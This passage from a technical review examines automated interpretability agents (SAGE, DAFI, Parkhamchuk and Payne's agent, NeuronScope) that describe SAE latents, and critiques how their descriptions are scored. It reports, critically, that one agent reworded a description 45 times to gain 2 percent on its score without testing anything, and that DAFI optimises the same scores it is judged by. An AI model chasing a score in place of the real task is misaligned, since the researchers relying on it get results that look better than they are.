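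MAIA's developers compared its descriptions with those from MILAN, an older one-step method, and those written by people who had the same tools. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose, from all 42 prompts, the seven that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it worst. If a description is good, images from the best-fitting prompts should activate the neuron much more than images from the worst-fitting ones. Pooling the prompts was sensible because it also tested each description on images meant for the other two. On artificial neurons whose function the developers knew, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by people.

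### SAGE

*SAGE*, from November 2025, applies the same approach to latents in language models. GPT-5 plays four roles:

- The Explainer reads ten top examples from Neuronpedia, notes the patterns in them and proposes four descriptions. Its instructions require at least one of these to concern text that should not activate the latent.
- The Designer writes a test text for each description, and the subject model reads it.
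- The Analyzer looks at the activation and accepts the description, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and asks for a different test.
- The Reviewer checks that every description has had two or three tests and can order more, up to three times. It then combines the accepted descriptions, so one latent may end up with several.

The researchers tested SAGE on ten latents from each of four layers in three subject models, 120 in all. As a baseline, they had GPT-5 describe the same latents in one step, by Neuronpedia's method and from examples drawn from the same source. This rules out a better model as the reason for any improvement. In the table, the baseline comes first and SAGE second:

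| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy, layer 3 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.22 → 0.54 |
| Generative accuracy, layer 7 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.54 |
| Generative accuracy, layer 11 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.12 → 0.23 |
| Generative accuracy, layer 23 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.09 → 0.28 |
| Correlation, average of the four layers | 0.60 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.68 |

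A written text counted as a success if it activated the latent more than half as strongly as the highest activation in the ten examples. Generative accuracy, averaged over all twelve layers, rose from 0.30 to 0.59. With ten latents per layer, a gain of 0.2 in any one layer could be partly luck. But all twelve layers improved, which would happen only once in 4,096 times if SAGE made no difference.

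The researchers call their other measure "predictive accuracy", but it is a simulation score, which is a correlation, calculated on held-out text with high, medium and low activations. Its average rose from 0.64 to 0.71, but eight of the twelve layers gained 0.05 or less.

Generative accuracy probably makes SAGE look better than it is. The agent accepts a description when a text written from it strongly activates the latent, and generative accuracy repeats that test with new texts. The correlation is a more independent check because it is measured on ordinary text that the agent did not write. SAGE's improvement on that measure is modest.

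### From "n't" to "can't"

One latent in Qwen3-4B shows how testing can narrow a description. The one-step description was "English negative contractions using 'n't'", often with auxiliary or modal verbs. SAGE tried a text with "won't" and later one with "don't", and the latent's activation was zero on both. In the final description, the latent detects the ending of "can't".

Even if all ten examples contained "can't", a one-step explainer couldn't have been sure that the latent responds only to that word. These were the examples that activated the latent most, and a latent for all such contractions might be most active on "can't". Testing the latent on one sentence with "don't" almost settles the question.

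The improved descriptions are also harder to read. SAGE's full description of the latent includes the phrases "orthography/punctuation/newline robust" and "moderate activations with occasional spillover". These are results from the agent's tests, but most readers would only want to know that the latent responds to "can't".

In another case, the tests found a boundary that would be hard to guess. SAGE describes one use of a Qwen latent as "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" or "hamster". Only the active words contain "msta" or "mstr". But the description also excludes plurals, and "hamstrings" contains "mstr", so a rule about letters can't fully explain the boundary. The exception may come from how the subject model divides words into tokens.

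### Testing with near misses

Texts written to fit a description can reveal that it is too broad, as "won't" did, but not that it is too narrow. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built a score that tests for both faults. A language model reads the description and writes texts that should activate the latent, along with near misses that shouldn't. Coverage C is the share of the first group that activates the latent above a threshold, and rejection R is the share of near misses that don't. The input score is their harmonic mean:

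input score = 2CR / (C + R)

For the "can't" latent, the description "n't contractions" would score lower on coverage. The description "'can't' in complaints" would keep its coverage but score lower on rejection, because the near misses would include "can't" in friendly sentences. An invented detail therefore lowers this score, but it would not lower generative accuracy.

On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, SAGE's descriptions had 84.6 percent coverage and 72.8 percent rejection. The latents were active on about 27 percent of the near misses, which suggests that many of the descriptions were too narrow. This may be because most of SAGE's tests are texts that fit the candidate description.

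Liu, Li and colleagues' own agent, DAFI, started from one-step descriptions and raised coverage from 83.8 to 91.6 percent and rejection from 80.4 to 91.2 percent. The one-step descriptions already had a higher input score (82.1) than SAGE's final descriptions (78.3). The starting point therefore matters a great deal, and SAGE's experiments may still have helped despite its lower score, since its starting descriptions may have been worse.

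DAFI's final scores are also somewhat inflated, because the agent tries to raise the same scores that the researchers use to evaluate it, and it keeps the best of up to ten rounds. The lower of the coverage and rejection scores fell for only one of 250 latents, but keeping the best round makes a fall almost impossible. The agent usually responds to low rejection by adding explicit exclusions to the description and writing harder near misses. This is questionable, because a near miss that activates the latent would normally be a reason to widen the description.

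One of DAFI's successes shows how a description can pass both tests and still leave out most of a latent's behaviour. Neuronpedia's 45 examples for the latent mostly had the English word "the" as the active token. DAFI fed the subject model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and found that the latent was active on "InThe", "Nella" and "Nel", among others. Its final description was Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the". This description scored 100 percent on both coverage and rejection, although it doesn't mention English. The near misses can't have exposed the omission, perhaps because the model that wrote them focused on Italian grammar. A detection test on ordinary text would probably have exposed it.

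Running experiments takes far more computation than writing a description in one step. Liu, Li and colleagues counted 796,000 tokens per latent for SAGE and 758,000 for DAFI, which also describes the latent's effect on output. EleutherAI's one-step method uses about 1,000 tokens, including both the prompt and the description.

### An agent that did no better than a single attempt

Parkhamchuk and Payne got a much less encouraging result in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research. They audited 50 of Delphi's descriptions, then gave an agent tools to address the faults they found. The agent could sample excerpts from any part of the activation range, read excerpts where the latent was inactive, see the tokens it promoted, amplify it while the subject model generated text, and score a draft description.

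Its most useful tool tested a description on texts that should activate the latent, texts that shouldn't, pairs of texts that differed only in the supposed trigger, and texts designed to prove the description wrong. For instance, sentences about music videos showed that the word "video" was not enough to activate a latent about recorded evidence.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated descriptions and did the scoring. Human experts in interpretability also described the latents, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and amplify latents. These are the average scores on 27 latents from Gemma 2 2B:

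| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one step | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare 58 percent for the experts with 82 for the agent and 84 for Delphi. The experts' figure is their detection score alone, while the other two are averages over all three scores. When the experts' three scores are also averaged, they trail the agent by 14 points rather than the 24 implied by the summary.

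Delphi's average score was 2.2 points higher than the agent's. This difference could be chance, but a large advantage for the agent is unlikely. Each had the highest score on 13 latents, and their scores had a correlation of 0.81. If scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

The agent did better on some latents where Delphi had failed. Delphi attributed one latent's activity to the preposition "on", while the agent correctly found that the latent responds to nouns related to television. The agent's descriptions were also usually shorter and easier to read.

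In other runs, the agent wasted its opportunities. On one latent, it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its description 45 times to try to improve its score by 2 percent, without running another experiment. In several runs, it made a correct description worse by refining it. Runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and by the end the agent tended to neglect its early findings. Giving it a tool to save notes and reread them before its final answer helped.

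The agent also learned little about how latents affect the subject model's output. It had a tool for amplifying latents but rarely used it, since the results didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's, because that style scored higher.

Running this agent costs $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, so using it on all 16,384 latents in a small SAE would cost about $6,400 to $28,000 and, judging by these scores, would not produce better descriptions.

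### Why the two studies disagree

Comparing the scores by type removes much of the disagreement. SAGE's large gain is in generative accuracy, which Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't measure. Both effects were small on predictions about existing text, where SAGE gained 0.07 in correlation while Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent lost four points in detection. Narrowing a description from "n't" to "can't" would also gain little on detection with random inactive text, as in the "stop" example.

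The baselines left different amounts of room for improvement. SAGE's one-step descriptions scored 0.30 on generative accuracy, while Delphi's scored 85 percent on detection. The SAGE baseline used only ten top examples, so its descriptions were likely to be too broad or too narrow, which left plenty for experiments to correct.

Weak activations also matter. SAGE's generative measure requires an activation above half the maximum, so its agent could ignore weaker, noisier activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent looked at examples from the whole range, and their experts tried to account for all of it. Descriptions that cover more of a latent's behaviour need more qualifications, which are hard for a scorer to apply.

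The choice of model may also explain some of the difference. GPT-5 ran SAGE's experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, ran the other experiments. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested their own agent and found that revised descriptions beat the original more often when a stronger model wrote them, though that comparison also has problems.

Neither sample is large. Twenty-seven latents from a single layer may not represent even that layer's SAE, and SAGE's 120 latents are ten from each of twelve layers. The next step would be to run both agents with the same model on the same few hundred latents and report generative accuracy, near-miss rejection and detection for each agent.

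### Do the scores or the latents set the ceiling?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the agent, Delphi and the experts may all be close to a ceiling, possibly one set by the latents themselves. A latent may have no short description that predicts its activity well if it has several unrelated uses, or if a more specific latent activates in its place in some cases. They call their evidence for this weak.

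The experts' results suggest that the scorer is responsible instead. For one latent, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5 percent on detection. The experts' description scored 59 percent. It said that the latent is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

If half of the test excerpts were active, as in Delphi's usual tests, a score of 97.5 percent means that the scorer accepted at least 95 percent of the active ones based on "so far". "Thus far" and "to date" can therefore account for very few of them, and mentioning these phrases could have raised the experts' score by at most 2.5 points. It should not have lowered their score by 38 points, because anything that fits Delphi's description also fits theirs, and random inactive text seldom contains any of the three phrases.

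The scorer must have misapplied the longer description. A score of 59 percent means that it accepted up to 82 percent of the inactive excerpts, rejected up to 82 percent of the active ones, or made some mixture of these errors. It may have accepted any excerpt with "so" or "to" because the latent is described as active on those words. If so, the experts' wording is partly to blame, since "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'" would have been harder to misread. Either way, the latent was not the problem, because a short description of it works almost perfectly.

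Another of the experts' descriptions, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5 percent on detection, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the description was accurate when they tested it by hand. Perhaps the scorer applied a different definition of "nonstandard".

The detection score can also measure the wrong thing, because it gives little credit for a correct account of a latent's effect. For a latent that anticipates words related to applications, the experts' description of this effect scored 55 percent, while Delphi's description of the text before such words scored 85.5 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the latents they examined are better described by their effects.

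The experts were only 1.6 points behind Delphi on the embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to apply the description. This is further evidence that the problem was mainly with the scorer, although the embedding score is also less sensitive to conditions such as "only in this phrase".

The case for blaming the latents rests on how concentrated their activity is. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the latents by the share of total activation that falls on their most common token:

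| Share on the most common token | Latents | Best score | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Under 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

Latents whose activity is spread over many tokens clearly got lower scores. But the "best" column appears to give the highest score that any of the three methods reached on each latent, and a different description might score higher. A latent with widely spread activity may have no good short description, or it may have one that none of the methods found or that the scorer couldn't apply.

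Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote a simple script that tried several ways of describing a latent and kept the highest-scoring description. It outperformed both Delphi and the agent, so scores above 84 percent were possible, even if some of its gain came from luck or from wording that suited the scorer. Similarly, the "buffer" latent's score rose sharply with a different choice of excerpts.

Poor latents don't necessarily get low scores, either, as Korznikov and colleagues found with SAEs whose decoder directions were nearly random.

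Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026), in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, argue that many latents that seem impossible to describe can be described with the help of experiments. Their agents improved prediction accuracy by 7.7 percent on difficult latents. They also worked out that one latent, which had puzzled the researchers, is active on tokens that express parallels between concepts. If "difficult" means that an earlier description scored badly, a second attempt would improve accuracy somewhat even without experiments, because some of the low scores were due to chance. The parallelism latent is still a good reason not to give up on a latent after one attempt.

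For latents with a clear pattern, the scorer and the test seem to be the tighter limit, but for diffuse latents the question is open. With little extra work, a stronger scorer could reassess the 81 descriptions that Parkhamchuk and Payne already have, using inactive text that resembles the active text. If the experts' scores rose sharply, the old scorer had been the limit. If every method still did badly on the diffuse latents, and people given the excerpts couldn't tell which ones belonged together, the latents themselves would be the more likely cause. McCann's discrimination score, which compares a latent with its neighbours, would also be worth adding.

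### New evidence or more reasoning?

An agent like SAGE differs from its one-step baseline in at least three ways: it gets new activations, reasons for much longer, and considers many descriptions before choosing one. No published study appears to separate the effects of all three, but several provide partial evidence.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to refining descriptions without new evidence. It splits GPT-4o's first description of a neuron into separate conditions and groups similar ones, so that a neuron with several uses gets several descriptions. GPT-4o then refines each description in up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round. It is given only its earlier descriptions and their scores. It writes no test texts and is not shown which excerpts the description got wrong.

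Refinement raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in each of the twelve layers tested, with 200 neurons per layer. SAGE's average gain in correlation was 0.07. The two gains were measured on different units with different simulators, but they show that a gain of this size doesn't require experiments.

The gain of 0.05 to 0.10 may not require much reasoning either. If 40 candidates have independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, the best is expected to score about 2.16s above the average. An s of only 0.02 to 0.05 would therefore be enough to produce the gain, and small changes of wording could easily cause that much variation. The paper seems to use the same held-out text to choose the best candidate and to report its score, so part of the gain would be luck. A control that asked for 40 rewordings without showing any scores would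 show whether the feedback mattered.

NeuronScope's descriptions also show why experiments would help. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier method's description was the names of certain American college towns, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town or city in the world. These make very different predictions about how the neuron responds to "Paris", but NeuronScope doesn't test them.

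Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent tests its description of a latent by writing twelve texts that should activate the latent and twelve matched ones that shouldn't. It revises the description up to four times. They rank the original description and the revisions on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64 percent of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

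These figures compare the original description with the best of four revisions, which favors the revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good and their scores were independent, one of the revisions would come first 80 percent of the time. If the revisions were almost identical to each other, the figure could be as low as 50 percent. The results with Gemini and Claude are therefore what one might expect without any improvement. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than the 20 percent expected from equally good descriptions with independent scores. A fair test would compare the original only with the final revision.

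The agent did find a real pattern in at least one case. The original description of a latent in the first layer was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. In its revisions, the agent recognised that the text was informal French, but all four revisions kept the condition about technology. Testing the latent on informal French text about another subject, such as cooking, would have shown whether that condition was needed.

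DAFI used the same model with different starting evidence. Descriptions based on Neuronpedia's examples had an input score of 82.1 before revision, compared with 72.7 for descriptions based on the scan of single tokens. After revision, the scores were 91.4 and 88.5. The experiments closed most of the gap, so they probably supplied some of the evidence that the single-token scan lacked.

Better reasoning about which experiments to run can also help. Liu, Li and colleagues had DAFI save lessons from earlier latents and consult them on new ones. With the same model and tools, the share of 50 held-out latents that passed every test rose from 58 to 92 percent, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. The tests also covered each latent's effect on output, so not all of this improvement is in describing the text that activates it.

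In one case, the effect of reasoning could not be separated from the effect of new evidence. None of the 255,994 tokens in the scan activated a certain latent. When the agent put the word "Despite" in front of each token, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". These activations were new evidence, but the agent had to think of "Despite" to get them.

A cleaner experiment would begin by letting an agent investigate a latent and saving every text it wrote, with the activations. Other copies of the same model would then describe the latent under four conditions:

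| | Answers immediately | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Original excerpts only | One-step baseline | Effect of reasoning |
| Original excerpts and the agent's test results | Effect of new evidence | Effect of both |

The SAGE comparison covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Filling in the other two would show how much a model gains from test results without reasoning about them, and how much it gains from reasoning without test results. The agent's reasoning would still have influenced the choice of texts, so another condition should use texts the agent didn't choose, such as random near misses. Such a study would also need a best-of-many control that uses the same number of tokens, since Parkhamchuk and Payne's script suggests that this simple method can beat an agent.

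## How descriptions go wrong: invented detail and surface patterns

A low score shows that a description is bad without showing what is wrong with it. The explainer may have left out a condition, added a false one, or followed a coincidence in its excerpts. It may also have described the text that activates a unit when the unit's effect on the output would have been easier to describe. Each kind of failure has its own test:

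| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| Too broad | Some text fits the description but leaves the unit inactive |
| Too narrow | Some text activates the unit but doesn't fit the description |
| Invented detail | Removing one condition from an activating text, and nothing else, leaves the unit active |
| Surface pattern | The pattern disappears in activating examples from another source or from weaker activations |
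| Wrong side | Amplifying the unit has an effect that is easier to describe than the text that activates it |
| Unreadable | A much shorter description predicts the unit's activity equally well |

The categories overlap. The description "idioms in cheerful text" is too narrow because it includes an invented detail, the mood, which comes from a surface pattern in the top examples. But an invented detail doesn't always narrow a description, since "idioms, often in cheerful text" still fits every idiom.

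Many scores miss invented detail. Suppose a description has precision P (the share of fitting texts that activate the unit) and recall R (the share of activating texts that fit). If the explainer adds a condition that makes no difference to the unit, and a share q of the texts that fit and activate it happen to meet the condition, the new values are

P′ = P and R′ = qR

If only one idiom in ten occurs in a cheerful passage, requiring a cheerful mood cuts the description's recall from 1 to 0.1, and detection accuracy on evenly sampled excerpts falls from 100 to 55 percent. Generative accuracy stays at 100 percent because every text written from the description still contains an idiom. Detection accuracy also stays at 100 percent if the test uses only top examples and all of them are cheerful.

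### An audit of 50 descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 latents in an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They also had a human description of each latent for comparison. A good description had to account for most of the latent's activity in one or two short sentences, hold up on edge cases and weak activations, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 failed on at least one of these points:

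| Main fault | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (too broad or too narrow) | 7 |
| Missed that the latent is about output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

The failure rate of 38 percent has a standard error of about seven points, and the smaller counts are very rough. The audit has no separate category for invented detail. A false condition would probably count as a sensitivity fault, so these figures don't show how common invented detail is.

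One of the two factual errors was describing latent 36, which is active on tokens ending in "u", as "short substrings". Parkhamchuk and Payne say that current models struggle to recognise patterns of characters from a handful of examples. Most tokens ending in "u" are probably short substrings, so the description could fit every excerpt without helping to predict which short substrings activate the latent. Llama missed the shared letters of the "buffer" latent in much the same way.

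Delphi's description of latent 44 has the opposite fault. It lists particular days of the week and words for time ranges, and runs to 89 words. Parkhamchuk and Payne say in 14 words that the latent responds to information about time in formal announcements of events. A list of what the excerpts contain is safe because it can't contradict them, but it leaves the reader to find the pattern that the explainer was supposed to find.

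### How invented detail gets in

An explainer model nearly always produces a description, because it is prompted to give one. Some prompts also call for detail. *SAGE* requires specific hypotheses and tells the explainer to prefer "Python import statements" to "programming". The narrower phrase is better if the excerpts support it, but the explainer gets the same instruction when they don't.

The excerpts will usually offer something to be specific about. Suppose an explainer might remark on any of m traits that have nothing to do with the unit, such as formal tone or past tense, and that each trait occurs in a share p of the activating texts. With n independent excerpts, the expected number of irrelevant traits that all the excerpts share is

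m · pⁿ

With 50 traits and p = 0.8, five excerpts share about 16 traits, ten share about five, and forty share almost none. Forty varied excerpts should protect well against this kind of coincidence. But top examples are often not independent, and forty near-copies of five texts protect little better than the five alone. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the excerpts with the highest activations were often so similar that they biased the explainer toward "the literal surface pattern" they shared.

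People also see patterns that aren't there. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set contained a pattern. In 29 of the sets, the sentences were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of these, only one did in another 11, and neither did in the remaining 14. The annotators could answer that they saw no pattern, an option that many explainer prompts don't mention.

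Once an explainer has picked up a coincidental pattern, every excerpt that shares the pattern seems to support the description. An excerpt without it would expose the mistake, but the explainer can make the description fit that excerpt too by adding "often" or "particularly".

### Testing the "Hates" latent one condition at a time

The explainer trained by He and colleagues correctly connected one Llama latent to the word "Hates" in film titles, whereas GPT-5 had described verbs ending in "-s". The trained explainer also described the latent as focusing on titles with "provocative or humorous themes". In the test text, a man writes down three film titles containing "Hates", starting with *The Dog Hates Mondays*, and laughs at how absurd they are. The latent's activation reached 12.44, about four times the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia.

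He and colleagues present this as a success, and compared with GPT-5's description it clearly is. But the text meets all the conditions at once, so the high activation doesn't show which of them matter. To find out, a researcher could start with a simple sentence, "They watched a film called *The Dog Hates Mondays*", and change one thing at a time:

| Condition to test | Changed sentence |
|---|---|
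| The word "Hates" | They watched a film called *The Dog Loves Mondays* |
| A film | They played a song called *The Dog Hates Mondays* |
| A title | They have a dog that hates Mondays |

The last change also removes the capital letter, so if the activation fell, the researcher would need another sentence to separate the two possible causes. Testing a description with k conditions this way takes only about k pairs, while testing every combination takes 2ᵏ texts. However, the pairs can miss cases where either of two conditions is enough on its own.

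Humour needs a different approach because Llama processes text from left to right. If the latent is active on "Hates", neither "Mondays" nor the laughter at the end of the test text can have influenced that activation. The text before the first "Hates" mentions only a man scribbling a list of films and the start of a title, "The Dog". A strong activation on that "Hates" would make the humour condition very doubtful. He and colleagues could check this using the activations from their existing text. They could then put the same title after a sentence about a grim war drama.

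The descriptions in *SAGE* raise the same question because they contain many conditions. For a latent about locks in computer code, the agent found that the latent was active on locking commands in Python, C++ and Java but not on "He turned the lock on the door." Those tests support the main claim. According to the description, the latent is also inactive on "unlock" and "Sherlock", but the paper doesn't report a test of either.

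Another of its descriptions is harder to believe. It says that a latent responds to word pieces ending in "m" regardless of case, but then ranks "UM" above "um". It also ranks three other endings and mentions occasional activity on "em" inside words. Activations vary with context, so a reliable ranking of five endings would require testing several words for each. Some of the ranking may rest on real measurements, but the paper doesn't list the tests behind each condition, so readers can't tell measured conditions from invented ones.

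### Patterns that belong to the sample

A surface pattern that is strong, consistent and obvious to everyone can still disappear in other text. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this for BERT, an older language model from Google. They turned each sentence into one vector and looked for the sentences with the highest values on a given neuron.

For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora all asked about the meaning of a song. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. An explainer given any one of these lists could easily have described the pattern, but its description would have failed on the other two. Across four collections of text, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

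Bolukbasi and colleagues then replaced the neurons with random directions v and ranked sentences by the dot product ⟨x, v⟩. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, compared with 80 percent for neurons. So a clear pattern in the top examples was not evidence that a neuron had a particular meaning.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and to share a topic or a structure. In a different collection, a different group of sentences is furthest along the same direction.

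This study covered neurons that have some value on every sentence. The problem may be smaller for SAE latents, which are inactive on nearly all text, but it still occurs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that descriptions scored much lower on random excerpts than on a mixture of random and top examples. Part of that drop comes from how the score is measured, since a latent is rarely active in random text, but part may come from descriptions that fit the top examples and not the rest of the latent's range.

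Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several collections of text. This would be easy to add to a pipeline like Delphi, which could draw the explainer's excerpts from one collection and the scorer's from another. A description such as "songs" would then fail. Held-out excerpts from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because the surface pattern holds there too.

### Confident descriptions from 2023

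The best-known audit of machine-written descriptions is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how misleading a high score can be. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Those 1,700 were the top 0.6 percent by GPT-4's own assessment.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fit each description, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words or phrases. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those fit the description. On average, the neurons were inactive on about a third of the words that fit their descriptions (precision 0.64), and half of the words that activated them didn't fit (recall 0.50). The neuron described as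 "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new F1 score, so even within the top group, a higher simulation score did not predict a higher F1 score.

Some descriptions were too vague to test properly. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 descriptions contained the phrase "related to", which can cover almost anything and so makes a description hard to prove wrong. The researchers suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing descriptions, which seems right for spelling patterns but very unlikely to work for tone or topic.

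They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their descriptions implied. In one type of test, GPT-2 XL completes a sentence whose ending depends on a concept, such as a number or a place. They replaced the values of selected neurons with those from a different sentence and checked whether the answer changed to match that sentence. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how well their activity tracked the concept had far more effect, so the model did contain useful neurons that the descriptions failed to identify.

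### When the latent is at fault

Sometimes the description is reasonable but the latent behaves oddly. To distinguish this from a bad description, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests latents without using descriptions. It gives 15 activating examples of a latent to GPT-4.1 mini, which writes ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of those ten texts that activate it.

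Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in a Gemma 2 2B SAE, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2 percent) had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as finding that most interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but these figures don't support that. The true share with poor sensitivity may be higher than measured, because the study's researchers excluded nearly four fifths of the latents they sampled, either for having too few examples or for going inactive when the excerpts were shortened.

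For the latents with poor sensitivity, better descriptions wouldn't help much. Human judges read 62 of the texts that had failed to activate their latents and rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent for texts that did activate the latents. If people can't see why a text fails to activate a latent, an explainer probably can't state the reason in a sentence. The study also found that adding a machine-written description to GPT-4.1 mini's prompt made its texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

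*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies latents that activate on a noun, but not when an adjective comes before it. Its results suggest that current descriptions may fit these latents somewhat less well than other latents. This would make sense, because activating examples can't show that an adjective switches the latent off.

The largest attempt to assign blame is more pessimistic about latents. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three experts sort all 16,384 latents of a Gemma 2 9B SAE, using 20 excerpts and three machine-written descriptions of each. The experts judged about a hundred latents each by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest:

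| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| No coherent pattern in the excerpts | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Explainers missed a pattern of form | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Explainers missed a pattern of context | 4% | 1% | 4% |

By these figures, explainer error was the problem for fewer than one latent in ten. In a few other cases, two latents split one concept arbitrarily. One was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Even the best short description, "words starting with 'sta'", is too broad because it includes "state".

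The percentages are much less reliable than the sample size suggests. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, labelled 233 latents as a reference. The experts' judgements agreed moderately well with these labels, with an average F1 score across categories of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. In the judgements made by hand, patternless latents still outnumbered missed patterns by 61 to 20.

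"No coherent pattern" means only that the expert didn't find one. One expert rejected the description "missing" for a latent, then accepted it after noticing phrases like "citation omitted" in the excerpts. Another remarked that patterns of form were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, so a latent like 36, whose pattern is a final "u", could easily be classed as patternless. Agents have also found patterns that had puzzled researchers, as with the latent for parallels between concepts. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures call for retraining the SAE and that refining the explainer's prompt wouldn't fix them. That conclusion is too strong until someone has let a good explainer run experiments on a sample of the supposedly patternless latents. One of the experts asked for a way to run such experiments by entering new text and seeing whether the latent activates.

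### Accurate descriptions of meaningless units

A description can also pass every test and still mislead readers who assume that a describable unit must be part of something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations of these randomized models. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

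For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the random and trained versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so the same word had different numbers each time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests where the high scores come from. A random network still responds in a consistent way to a particular word, and an SAE can pick that up. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activity,

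H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. H is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract matters. In random models it tended to stay low.

The descriptions of the random models' latents are therefore probably correct. "The word 'river'" is the right description of a latent that is active only on that word, whether or not the network has learned anything about rivers. By contrast, the latents of the untrained SAE that Paulo and colleagues tested had no pattern to describe. Korznikov and colleagues got nearly normal scores from SAEs with almost random decoder directions, a result closer to that of Heap and colleagues. Neither more reasoning nor a better explainer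 would help, because the description contains no mistake. Running the same pipeline on a randomised model gives a baseline, and reporting entropy next to the scores shows whether the latents do more than recognise words.

### Units better described by their effects

Seven of the 19 failures in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit involved latents whose effect on the output was easier to describe than the text that activates them. Delphi doesn't show the explainer which tokens a latent promotes, so the explainer had little chance of getting these right.

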